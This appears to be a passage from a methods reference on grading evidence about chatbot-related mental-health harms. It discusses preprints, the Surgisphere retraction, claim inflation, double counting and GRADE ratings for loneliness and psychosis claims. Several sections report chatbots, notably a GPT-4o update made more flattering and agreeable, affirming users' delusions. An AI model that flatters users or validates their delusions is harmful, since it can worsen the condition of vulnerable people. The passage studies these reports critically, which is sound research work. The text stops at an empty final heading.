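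News of the withdrawal reached other researchers slowly. Hill's *Preliminary meta-analysis of randomized trials of ivermectin to treat SARS-CoV-2 infection* had relied on the trial, and the journal retracted the analysis and printed a revised version. Cruciani's team, still unaware of the withdrawal weeks later, submitted a review in August 2021 that included the trial, though they rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

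The Surgisphere affair is a reason not to exclude preprints, although the preceding case seems to support excluding them. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a peer-reviewed study based on hospital records from a company called Surgisphere. The study suggested that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, did not help COVID-19 patients and might harm them. The World Health Organization put trials of the drug on hold because of these findings, according to SPS's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*.

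Outside researchers noticed that Surgisphere claimed more hospital patients in some countries, including the UK, than those countries had in total. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, who had co-written the study, then commissioned an independent review. Their *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (2020) explains that Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset, citing its agreements with clients. They retracted the study about two weeks after it appeared. Another study based on Surgisphere's data, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was retracted for the same reason.

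A rule against preprints would have kept out the ivermectin trial but let in both Surgisphere papers. Checking whether anyone outside the team had examined the raw data would have raised doubts about all three. Peer reviewers usually judge the manuscript rather than the raw data, so a competent manuscript can pass review even if its data don't exist.

### What waiting costs, and what readers notice

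The median delay between preprint and journal article was 76 days in the early sample and 121 days in the later one. Delays are probably longer for other subjects, because many journals hurried COVID-19 papers through. Brietzke, Gomes and colleagues (2023), in *Should systematic reviews and meta-analyses include data from preprints?*, note that publication can take more than a year. By the time a chatbot study is published, the developer may have replaced the model.

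Leaving out preprints can also distort a review's result. *Incorporating Preprints in Systematic Reviews* (Tong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combined six published articles on hydroxychloroquine and deaths from COVID-19. The risk ratio was 1.49 (1.04 to 2.16), which suggests that the drug increased the risk of death. Tong and colleagues then estimated each preprint's chance of publication and added the four with a chance above 50%. The ratio fell to 1.02 (0.68 to 1.54), in line with the later consensus that the drug made no difference.

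Their method of choosing preprints deserves less trust than this result suggests. The score draws on early citations, downloads and the last author's publication record, which measure attention and reputation better than accuracy. Their second example is corticosteroids, which later research found probably save lives in severe cases. The preprints pointed towards that benefit more than the published articles did, but the scores reduced the preprints' influence and moved the average away from the later finding. Tong and colleagues' paper is also itself a preprint. Still, the hydroxychloroquine example shows that reviewing only published papers isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

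The premise about readers has the strongest support. Oikonomidi and colleagues found that, for studies with both a preprint and a journal article, a median of 29% of citations went to the preprint. The server medRxiv linked to the journal version for only 26 of the 61 preprints that had one. Davidson and colleagues describe two small, biased preprints that wrongly suggested smoking protected people from COVID-19. After wide media coverage, nicotine purchases rose in some countries.

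But this is mainly an argument for labelling preprints clearly. If a framework excludes them, people will still read about them in the news, but without an explanation of what is wrong with them. Excluding them also lets readers assume that "peer-reviewed" means "checked", which was the mistake in the Surgisphere case. It is better to include preprints and to state beside each citation which version is cited and whether outsiders can examine the data.

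### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed preprint, shows why such labels are useful. The researchers divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without any tools. After three sessions each, 18 people returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

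Scalp sensors recorded participants' electrical brain activity while they wrote. The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals at different points on the scalp are linked. These users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them.

The researchers themselves used strong language first. Their subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", and they conclude in the abstract that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". Headlines went further and warned that ChatGPT might be eroding people's critical thinking, but brain connectivity during a timed essay is weak evidence of that.

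In *Commentary on Kosmyna* (early 2026), Stanković, Hirche and colleagues praised the project but questioned many of its conclusions. They calculated that it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, a stricter standard than the usual 80%. The fourth session had only 18 people across two groups. The project team had run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without making clear how they corrected for so many. The study's results and discussion sections were also inconsistent about which group quoted its essays more accurately after the swap.

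A more basic objection is that a group with fewer significant connections in the recordings does not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another. Even if connectivity was weaker, the cause could be lower motivation or a different way of working. Stanković and colleagues add that the search-engine group quoted its essays about as well as the unaided group, although it also relied on a tool, which doesn't fit the idea that people do worse the more they delegate.

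The original study was still a preprint when this critique appeared. The study is a small, disputed first result about one writing task, so it could justify a larger study but not an indicator of lasting cognitive harm. The critique is also a preprint, so a framework that excluded preprints could cite neither the study nor the objections to it.

### How claims grow stronger when people retell them

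Østergaard's group also posted its Danish study of psychiatric records as a preprint before a journal published it, and both versions use the same cautious phrase, "potentially harmful consequences".

| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* | Chatbot use had "potentially harmful consequences" for 38 patients | |
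| News item from Aarhus University | Chatbots "may worsen mental illness" | Little, and the text adds that the study does not document a direct causal link |
| Headline in Futurism, a technology news site | Chatbot use "can cause mental illness to get worse" | A possible cause became an established one |
| Incident monitor of the OECD | Use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides" | The claim became one of direct cause, and deaths appeared |

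The journal article states that the clinical notes are "by no means" evidence of a causal effect. It lists six patients under suicidal thoughts or self-harm but reports no suicides.

Dupré's Futurism article, *Chatbot Use Can Cause Mental Illness to Get Worse, Research Finds*, also says the researchers found that the risks may be "severe or even fatal" for some people. The phrase comes from the journal article's introduction, which summarises earlier reports, most of them from news media and online forums. The journal article repeated a press claim as background, and Futurism then reported it as a finding.

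The OECD's wording comes from text that its monitor labels as AI-generated, with a warning not to treat it as the organisation's official view. The entry also mentions legal actions, which the Danish team did not study, so it probably mixes the study with lawsuits that appeared in the same news coverage. The monitor's categories may also have encouraged the stronger wording. The entry is classified as an "incident" rather than a "hazard" on the grounds that harm has already happened and that AI played a pivotal part. A study that finds real illness but an uncertain cause fits neither label well. Quoting the entry as "the OECD found" would remove the remaining signs of doubt.

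Scientists also inflate claims when they cite research. Davidson and colleagues describe the earlier comparison of preprints as finding "significant changes in results and abstract's conclusions" in 55% of 66 pairs. The 55% includes pairs with any change in either the results or the conclusion. Results changed in 38% of the pairs and conclusions in 29%. Isabelle Boutron is an author of both papers, so familiarity with the original work did not prevent the error.

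Wording can be careful without being vague. *The Parallel Consultation* accepts that case reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions, but adds that they "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis". The maintainers of a framework could routinely match verbs to study designs. For example, they could write that clinicians "recorded" worse delusions after chatbot use, or that a survey "found an association" between use and loneliness. They would use "increased" or "reduced" only for a comparison that can separate cause from coincidence, such as a sound randomised trial. Writers should base their wording on a study's results, since stronger verbs often first appear in abstracts and press releases.

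### One event counted several times

Repetition can also make evidence look stronger when one case is counted many times. Suppose a man becomes delusional after months of chatbot use and is admitted to hospital. His sister tells a reporter, and five outlets run the story. The family sues the company. Two incident databases create entries from the coverage, the sister fills in a support group's form, and a researcher finds the man in a study of hospital records. Someone who treats each of these records as a separate case would count ten cases instead of one.

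Records described in the same article can seem to confirm each other. Dupré's article on the Danish study also describes a Californian plaintiff who blames ChatGPT for his psychosis and gave the outlet an interview. His lawsuit and interview are two accounts from the same person, and neither is evidence of what happened in Denmark.

Counting the entries in a review can give the wrong number of people. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists its evidence as numbered cases, but Case 13 is a review of 36 cases from the media and Case 14 is a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT's clinical uses. The 36 media cases may also be the ones Hudon counted in news articles, so adding the two figures could count the same people twice.

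To avoid double counting, the indicator's maintainers should count people and give each one an identifier built from details such as age, country, product, month and outcome. Two records that match on all of these probably describe the same person. Support groups and hospitals rightly remove names, so exact matching will often be impossible, and the maintainers should then publish a range. If the 185 Human Line accounts all describe different people, adding Hudon's 36 news cases gives a total of between 185 and 221, depending on the overlap. They should file records about the same person together, because each kind can add different evidence. A lawsuit may make chat logs public, and hospital notes may reveal an earlier illness.

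### Conflicts of interest and company-held data

Surgisphere's refusal to share its data is relevant to chatbots because companies hold most of the conversations. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a journal article about patients at a German clinic, states that OpenAI's data show signs of "severe mental distress" in over a million users.

That wording is vaguer than OpenAI's, which referred to explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The change of source matters more, because if a framework cites the article, an unvalidated company estimate will look like a peer-reviewed finding. The article's peer reviewers could not have checked a count made from OpenAI's logs. The framework's keepers should cite OpenAI directly and record that no outsider has had access to the data.

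Companies have reason to keep conversations private, but outsiders could still check their figures. An independent team could work inside the company's systems, choose its own random sample of conversations, judge them without seeing the company's labels and take away only totals. Until someone does this, a company's figure can help researchers decide what to investigate, but a framework should not use it as a baseline for judging whether harm is rising.

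A conflict-of-interest declaration doesn't establish whether a team is honest, since honest teams may have conflicts and a declaration of none may be false. Brietzke and colleagues cite research in which preprints were less likely than journal articles to report conflicts, funding sources and data on individual participants, though other studies found no significant differences. medRxiv now requires authors to declare conflicts. In chatbot research, a useful declaration would list payments and also state whether the company behind the chatbot employed any of the authors, supplied the model or the logs, or could delay publication.

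A conflict of interest can bias results in either direction, depending on who has it. A developer has more to gain from a finding of safety than from one of harm, so its reports of harm deserve somewhat more trust. Support groups and people suing a company have the opposite interest.

### What evidence reaches US regulators

These habits affect policy because regulators receive much of their evidence second-hand. When a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone may submit a comment. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI. The researchers used language models to extract the citations and tested the results against human-annotated documents.

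Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to papers that were still preprints on the day the comment arrived. The share ranged from 26.4% among trade associations to 51.0% among civil society groups, but the differences between types of commenter were not significant after the team allowed for comment length and repeated comments by the same organisations. Journals or other peer-reviewed venues later published 401 of the 921 different preprints cited (43.5%). Many of the others were recent, so they had not necessarily failed review.

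Rejecting preprints would deprive regulators of about two-fifths of the research that commenters cite on AI. Accepting them without labels is also risky, because commenters often cite themselves. More than half of the 779 organisations cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them produced 54.8% of all self-citations. An agency that measured expert agreement by counting citations could mistake one organisation's repeated self-citations for a consensus.

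Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Preprints made up 64.1% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 self-citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study.

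The study's discussion goes beyond its results when it concludes that businesses "most often refer to their own research". Self-citations made up 40.3% of the works universities cited and 15.6% of those businesses cited. The study also covers AI regulation in general, not mental health, and does not examine what commenters used each citation to argue, so a preprint mentioned as unproven counts the same as one presented as settled.

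### A model evidence statement

An evidence statement is a short text attached to an indicator that describes the evidence behind it, how certain that evidence is and when someone last checked it. The table contains a completed example for the Danish study, which began as a preprint.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Clinical notes on 38 psychiatric patients were compatible with chatbot use having harmed their mental health |
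| Design | Keyword search of health records, with two researchers judging the notes; no comparison group |
| Sample | 53,974 patients of one Danish region's psychiatric services, September 2022 to June 2025 |
| Model version | Unknown; the search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and variant spellings |
| Publication status and version date | Preprint, since replaced by a peer-reviewed article in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* (2026); cite the article |
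| Funding and data access | No funding for the study; one author declares outside research grants and holdings in investment funds; Danish privacy law prevents sharing of the records |
| Certainty | Very low for the claim that chatbots caused the harm |
| Date last checked | December 2026 |

The claim comes first because the other fields depend on it. For example, the same records give strong evidence that Danish clinicians were writing about chatbots, and very weak evidence that chatbots made patients worse. A framework that uses a study to support more than one claim therefore needs a separate certainty rating for each.

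The version date can change what a citation means. Without one, a citation to the OpenAI and MIT trial could refer to the first version, which reported that voice and text affected loneliness differently, or to the revision, which did not report this difference. The entry for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* should include "version 1, 10 June 2025" if the keepers read that version, and it should mention the published critique.

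The last field should record the date when someone last checked for new versions, corrections and retractions, even if they found none. If Cruciani's team had looked up the ivermectin preprint on the day they submitted their review, they would have found that it had been withdrawn.

Few readers will study eight rows beside every indicator, so the keepers also need a version of a line or two: "One Danish records study found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. It had no comparison group and did not identify the chatbot versions. Peer-reviewed; certainty very low; last checked December 2026." A journalist could copy that into a story without making the claim stronger.

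## Grading the certainty of a body of evidence

The "very low" in the Danish study's evidence statement is a rating from GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method for judging how far to trust research findings. More than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the WHO, according to the handbook of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. GRADE users give one rating to all the studies on an outcome, rather than rating each study separately. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025) defines certainty as how sure one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range.

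| Certainty | Raters' confidence in the estimate | Matching wording for a harm |
|---|---|---|
| High | They are confident that the true effect lies where they say | Heavy use increases loneliness |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could differ substantially | Heavy use likely increases loneliness |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially | Heavy use may increase loneliness |
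| Very low | The true effect is likely to differ substantially | It is very uncertain whether heavy use increases loneliness |

Reviewers in a hurry sometimes merge the bottom two levels. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid reviews methods series*, advise against this because readers already know the four levels. The steps below follow Core GRADE, a simplified version of GRADE that the medical journal *The BMJ* published in seven articles in 2025.

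### The question and the threshold

Raters begin by dividing the question into a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). For a harm, the intervention is the exposure, such as heavy chatbot use. "Do AI companions make people lonely?" specifies almost none of this. Studies could answer a fuller version, such as "Among adults who use a companion app, does an hour or more a day for six months lead to more loneliness on the UCLA scale than ten minutes a day or less?"

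Raters then choose the threshold. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two options, zero effect or the smallest difference that patients would consider important. In one of its examples, corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients with pneumonia (95% confidence interval 6 to 52). The whole interval lies above zero, so raters who ask whether the drugs prevent any deaths have no reason to lower the rating for imprecision. Raters who consider preventing ten deaths per 1,000 the smallest important benefit would lower it, because the true figure could be only six.

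The importance of an increase in risk depends on its absolute size. If a chatbot doubled the risk of psychosis, it would add one case per 10,000 users where the usual risk is one in 10,000, but 100 cases per 10,000 where the usual risk is one in 100.

### Starting levels and the ROBINS tools

Randomised trials start at high certainty and observational studies start at low, because statistical adjustment may not remove every other difference between people who chat with a chatbot for hours and people who don't.

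Some reviewers assess observational studies with ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomised Studies of Interventions), a detailed set of questions about how a study's results could be biased. A related tool, ROBINS-E, covers exposures such as heavy chatbot use. Observational studies assessed with ROBINS-I start at high certainty, but this usually doesn't raise their final rating. Reviewers use the tool to assess confounding (the influence of other differences between the groups) and bias from how people came to be in the study. Cochrane expects them to deduct two levels for these problems unless they can justify a smaller deduction in detail, and notes that very few such cases exist.

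Suppose a survey follows users of AI companions for a year and loses over half of them. Raters who don't use ROBINS-I start at low certainty, deduct one level for the losses and reach very low. Raters who use ROBINS-I start at high, deduct two levels for confounding and one for the losses, and also reach very low. A team that mixes the two methods can make mistakes. If it starts at high and forgets to deduct for confounding, it rates the survey moderate. If it starts at low and deducts for confounding, it counts confounding twice, because the low starting point already accounts for it.

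### Five reasons to lower a rating

A serious problem usually costs one level and a very serious one costs two. No rating can fall below very low.

Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers ran their studies. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, classify each study as being at low or high risk of bias, then ask which kind dominates. If the low-risk studies provide enough evidence and disagree with the rest, raters use only the low-risk studies and do not lower the rating. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, trials at high risk of bias suggested the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days and trials at low risk suggested one day, so the reviewers reported one day. The direction of bias matters too. People who know they have been given a companion app may expect comfort and report less loneliness. If they reported more loneliness, that expectation could not explain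 the result.

Inconsistency means that studies disagree without a good explanation. One possible explanation is that an app harms some people and helps others. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users with limited social networks who seek emotional support from companions. According to *Core GRADE 3* (2025), such a subgroup finding is more credible if the groups were compared within one trial, a statistical test supports the difference between them, and researchers predicted its direction as one of only a few hypotheses. The article's headline refers to loneliness, but the finding it describes is about wellbeing.

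That mismatch is an example of indirectness. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, advise against lowering a rating merely because participants were somewhat older or younger than the people of interest, since relative effects seldom vary much with age. They are much stricter about surrogate measures, which can lower a rating by two levels. In patients with kidney failure, for example, measures of calcium and phosphate metabolism are poor surrogates for broken bones and lower the rating by two levels, while bone density is a better surrogate and may lower it by only one. A chatbot's score for endorsing delusions should be treated as a poor surrogate until someone shows that it predicts what happens to users.

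For imprecision, raters deduct one level if the confidence interval crosses the threshold, and usually two if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. They can also deduct a level for a very large effect from a small sample, because such effects often shrink in later studies. For outcomes such as a loneliness score, Guyatt and colleagues suggest a total of 800 participants as a rule of thumb.

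Publication bias arises when researchers or companies publish only the results they like. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of the registered trials positive. Raters usually can't see what is missing, so they record publication bias as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected".

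### When a rating can go up

Raters can upgrade evidence from sound observational studies by one level if an exposure more than doubles or halves a risk, and by two if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Confounding rarely produces differences that large. The odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which is enough to upgrade the evidence by one level.

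Certainty can also rise when harm increases with exposure, but this pattern can mislead. Several early studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. The cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. Loneliness could create a similar pattern in chatbot studies, because lonelier people may chat for longer.

### Rating the loneliness claim

The ratings below are this reference's own judgement. No guideline panel has issued them.

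These ratings address the question above, about an hour or more of companion use a day. The threshold is zero because the claim is only that heavy use increases loneliness, not by how much. GRADE users normally choose what to rate based on a combined estimate. If that estimate were near zero, they would rate their certainty in "little or no effect". There is no combined estimate here, so these ratings are of certainty in the claim as worded.

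| Step | Randomised trials | Observational studies |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Companion against word games or a journal; wellness companion against nothing; stopping AI use | Time spent chatting in the trial by Fang and colleagues; surveys by Folk and Dunn and Zhang and colleagues |
| Starting level | High | Low |
| Risk of bias | Down one: participants knew their task and reported their own loneliness | Down one: both surveys lost many people |
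| Inconsistency | Down one: no clear difference in two trials, relief in one, and less loneliness after stopping in another | No change: the main associations point the same way |
| Indirectness | Down one: a few minutes a day for weeks, or AI use in general | Down one: light use, any social chatbot, or wellbeing instead of loneliness |
| Imprecision | Down one: the two null trials allow both harm and benefit | No change: enough people in total |
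| Publication bias | Undetected | Undetected |
| Rating up | Does not apply | None: lonely people may choose to chat more |
| Result | Very low | Very low |

The deductions for the trials add up to four levels, one more than is needed to reach very low, so a rater who rejected any one deduction would still rate the evidence very low. The same is true of the observational studies, whose deductions add up to two levels when one is enough.

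Imprecision could have lowered the certainty rating of the trial evidence more. Pooling the trial by Guingrich and Graziano with Li's comparison of a chatbot and a journal would still give a 95% interval of about ±0.21 standard deviations around the estimate. If the estimate were near zero, the interval would include both a worthwhile benefit and a worrying harm.

The observational evidence is indirect, which is easy to overlook because every study involves chatbots and some measure of social life. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Zhang and colleagues studied companion users, but not loneliness itself.

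*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that people felt less lonely after single sessions, which is a different outcome from loneliness after months of heavy use. That short-term relief is therefore no reason to lower the trials' certainty rating.

The "very low" rating applies to the claim that heavy use causes loneliness, but an indicator may not need to show causation. If heavy users tend to be lonely, a developer can treat heavy use as a sign that someone may need support, whichever came first. For questions about prediction, GRADE users start observational studies at high certainty, since researchers don't need to randomise anyone to learn whether two things are associated. Deducting one level for dropout and one for indirectness leaves low certainty that heavy companion use is associated with greater loneliness.

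The wording of each finding should match its certainty rating: "Heavy companion use may go with greater loneliness. It is very uncertain whether the use causes the loneliness." By this standard, the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* overstates Folk and Dunn's survey when it reports that even small increases in chatbot use "made a difference" to loneliness. Dunn's comment in the article that turning to AI can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness is closer to the evidence.

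### Rating the psychosis claim

The second question is whether weeks of conversation with a current chatbot that affirms a user's delusions worsen symptoms in people with psychosis or early signs of it, compared with the same amount of conversation with a chatbot that doesn't. The threshold is again zero. Both groups use a chatbot because, if researchers compared users with non-users, lost sleep or time spent alone could explain a difference even if the chatbot's agreement did no harm.

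| Step | Cases and medical records | Tests of models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Low | High for what a model writes, because testers control the comparison |
| Risk of bias | Down one: no comparison group | No change |
| Inconsistency | Unclear: there are no estimates to compare | No change: every model tested affirmed some delusions |
| Indirectness | Down one: mostly replaced models | Down three: two for a surrogate measure, one because no patients took part |
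| Imprecision | Unclear: there is no estimate of effect | No change |
| Publication bias | Undetected; selective reporting of cases counts under risk of bias | Undetected |
| Rating up | None: there is no relative risk | Does not apply |
| Result | Very low | Very low |

GRADE was designed for studies of people, so the second column extends it beyond its intended use. The column is still useful because it shows where the inference from a chatbot's reply to a patient's symptoms is weakest.

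Case series can sometimes provide high-certainty evidence. Guyatt and colleagues describe records of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 went to hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. The study didn't need a comparison group, because these events almost never happen within a given month to people who haven't had the procedure. This exception doesn't apply to psychosis, which also occurs in people who don't use chatbots. It doesn't apply even to delusions about AI, since the Vanderbilt team found them in patients with no recorded chatbot use.

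### Evidence from models that companies have replaced

Continuous glucose monitors for people with diabetes have changed so quickly that guideline panels have had to choose between leaving out studies of old devices and including them at lower certainty. Guyatt and colleagues treat the difference between old and current devices as indirectness. Leaving out studies of old chatbots would discard most of the evidence on psychosis, so it is better to include them at lower certainty.

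Two antibody treatments for COVID-19 show how laboratory tests can determine how far to lower a certainty rating when the evidence is indirect. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that the treatments saved lives. When the omicron variant spread, laboratory work showed that the antibodies neutralised it far less well. No one had run trials against omicron, but the World Health Organization's panel concluded that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the treatments. Testing a new chatbot on old conversations could similarly show how far to lower the certainty of evidence from earlier chatbots.

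Much of the detailed evidence about delusional conversations comes from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly nine in ten of the chatbot messages behind *DelusionEval*. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering and agreeable, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. The reports of harm that followed do not by themselves show that GPT-4o, or this update in particular, was to blame. GPT-4o was the main model in the most widely used chatbot for over a year, so it would dominate the reports even if it were no worse than its rivals.

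The update was also available too briefly to explain delusions that grew over many weeks, though it could have worsened some that had already begun. Because its timing was unrelated to any user's mental health, researchers could treat it as a natural experiment and compare signs of crisis in the same users before, during and after it. They would need OpenAI's logs, because the 86 Human Line accounts that give a date for the start of the harm are too few. If those dates were spread evenly over a year, about one would fall within any four days, and even a threefold rise would be hard to distinguish from chance.

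The episode also shows why "GPT-4o" is an inadequate label, since versions with that name behaved differently. A useful label includes the product, the model and its dated version, the dates of the conversations, and whether features such as memory, voice or a companion character were on. For long studies, the dates may be the only way to work out which models people used. Zhang and colleagues ran their surveys between September 2024 and May 2026, long enough that one participant's answers could describe several models.

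With good labels, a framework's keepers can run the old and new models on the same recorded conversations, with the same judging model and settings, and apply a rule that they published beforehand. The cut-offs below are only a proposal, for claims about a particular product:

| New model's rate of the behaviour, compared with the old model's | Deduction for the change of model |
|---|---|
| At least 75% as high | None |
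| From 25% to just under 75% | One level |
| Under 25% | Two levels |
| Nobody has repeated the test | One level, until someone does |

In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 showed delusion-linked behaviour 31% as often as GPT-4o, so evidence about GPT-4o would lose one level of certainty when applied to GPT-5.4. Under the last row, a developer could not discard unfavourable evidence by releasing a new model without testing it. Developers would have to keep old versions available to testers, or at least store those versions' replies.

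The rate at which a new model affirms delusions isn't enough to establish whether older evidence about chatbots that validate delusions applies to it. If the new model affirms delusions less often, fewer people will encounter the behaviour, but it may harm those people just as much. The indicator's keepers should therefore also have clinicians compare the new model's affirming replies with the old one's. If the replies are much alike, the evidence about their effects on people carries over. If the new model affirms delusions more subtly, or brings them up again from memory weeks later, the old cases are weaker evidence about its effects.

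### Objections to using GRADE for these harms

As the colonoscopy study shows, claims about a rare harm are hard to rate above "very low" when the illness also occurs without the exposure and there is no comparison group. Rarity itself isn't the obstacle. Critics may still object that the rating is uninformative if nearly every claim about a rare harm receives it. Raters can also be too harsh. *GRADE concept article* (2026) describes a concern that reviewers emphasise possible bias without asking whether it could explain the result. It recommends checks such as negative controls, which are comparisons where the suspected cause should have no effect. If heavy chatbot use predicted relapse, researchers could check whether watching films late at night predicted it equally well. If it did, lost sleep would be a likelier explanation than anything the chatbot wrote.

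The objection is partly right. *An approach to quantifying the potential importance of residual confounding* (2021) points out that small relative effects can matter a great deal when many people are exposed, although confounding can easily produce them. If about 180,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would develop psychosis in a year anyway, a 10% increase would mean 18,000 more cases. But a 10% increase would be far too small to justify rating up the evidence, so good observational studies might never get beyond low certainty, though how strongly to act on a low rating is a separate decision.

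Readers may take "low certainty" to mean "no harm", and a company could exploit that mistake. "It is very uncertain whether heavy use increases loneliness" is easy to confuse with "heavy use has little or no effect on loneliness", but the second sentence requires high certainty and a narrow interval around zero. When certainty is very low, the true effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate. A framework should therefore require each rating to be published with the full sentence and a note on what would change the rating, such as a trial in which heavy users cut back.

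Raters also disagree. Guyatt and colleagues report that reviewers agree poorly when they use RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for judging bias in trials, and that teams often use ROBINS-I incorrectly. Teams also define a high-risk study differently. In the reviews they describe, one team required a single serious flaw, another required two, and a third required three. Guyatt and colleagues consider one or two reasonable. GRADE cannot remove such disagreements, but it requires raters to write down each deduction and the reason for it, so a reader who thinks the psychosis claim deserves a better rating can identify the step in dispute. In standard practice, two people rate the evidence independently and then agree on a rating. If time is short, Gartlehner and colleagues accept one rater and a second person who checks the reasons. For a developer's framework, at least one of the two should come from outside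 the company.

A method that favours trials does not set an impossible standard, even though no ethics committee would approve a trial that might cause psychosis. Researchers can randomly assign people to less exposure instead of more, as in a staggered release of a safer version. Observational studies can also reach moderate or high certainty if the effect is large. Doctors warned parents against putting babies to sleep on their fronts because of observational evidence, without a trial that assigned babies to that position.

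### IARC's hazard classes

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, separates whether something can cause harm from how much harm it causes, two questions that a single GRADE rating can blur. IARC's panels answer only the first question. They judge the evidence from people, animals and biological mechanisms separately, then place the agent in one of four groups: carcinogenic (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B) or not classifiable (3).

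IARC places both tobacco smoke and processed meat in Group 1 because the evidence that they cause cancer is convincing, though the size of the risk differs greatly. Its panel estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. Smoking makes lung cancer many times more likely.

For psychosis, the question is whether a chatbot that validates delusions can worsen the illness in anyone at all. IARC's panels call human evidence "limited" when studies show a credible association that bias or chance might explain, and "inadequate" when studies can't establish whether an association exists. The chatbot cases lack comparison groups, so "inadequate" fits them better. There are no animal studies to compensate. Models affirm delusions, and agreeable replies made people overconfident about a puzzle, but this evidence on mechanisms is only suggestive. The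 closest equivalent, again in this reference's judgement, is Group 3, which IARC does not treat as a finding of safety. A single sound study finding more relapses among patients whose chatbots affirmed their delusions could move the claim to "possibly".

A framework that borrowed this idea would have one field for whether the harm can happen and another for how often it does. Better case reports with complete chat logs could gradually make the first answer more certain, even if the frequency remained unknown. The main risk is that the public would read the class as a measure of danger, as many people did when they heard that bacon was in the same group as cigarettes.

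### Bradford Hill's considerations

The statistician Bradford Hill proposed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses these criteria for drug reports. The table applies all nine to the psychosis claim.

| Consideration | Evidence on chatbots that validate delusions |
|---|---|
| Strength: is the association large? | Unknown, because there is no comparison group |
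| Consistency: do different researchers find it? | Similar cases in several countries, though some reports may describe the same people |
| Specificity: does the exposure lead to one particular harm? | Weak, because psychosis has many causes |
| Temporality: does the exposure come first? | Supported in a few cases with chat logs, and unclear in most |
| Gradient: does more exposure bring more harm? | Not established in patients |
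| Plausibility: is there a believable mechanism? | Yes: agreement may strengthen a false belief, and long nights of chatting cost sleep |
| Coherence: does it fit what else is known about the illness? | Partly: delusions often draw on new technology, which also fits the view that AI is only a theme |
| Experiment: does removing the exposure reduce the harm? | Second-hand reports of delusions fading after people stopped or switched chatbots |
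| Analogy: do similar exposures cause similar harm? | Some people take on the delusion of someone close to them, and some improve when the two separate |

Several of Hill's considerations overlap with GRADE. Strength and gradient are GRADE's main reasons for rating certainty up, and consistency is one of its five domains. Plausibility, coherence and analogy have no separate place in GRADE, so Hill's list would let clinicians record knowledge that a GRADE table leaves out. That knowledge needs careful handling because plausibility is the easiest consideration to satisfy. For example, doctors had a plausible reason to suppress extra heartbeats with drugs that turned out to kill patients.

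Hill did not intend his considerations as a checklist to score, and he thought none of them alone could prove or disprove a cause. Two reviewers could fill in the same table and reach different conclusions, and they would have no rule for finding the step where they disagreed. The list is therefore a poor replacement for a GRADE rating, but it is useful for deciding what to study next. For instance, researchers could gather evidence on strength, gradient and experiment by tracking relapses among patients who share their chat logs during a staggered release.

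## Acting when certainty is low

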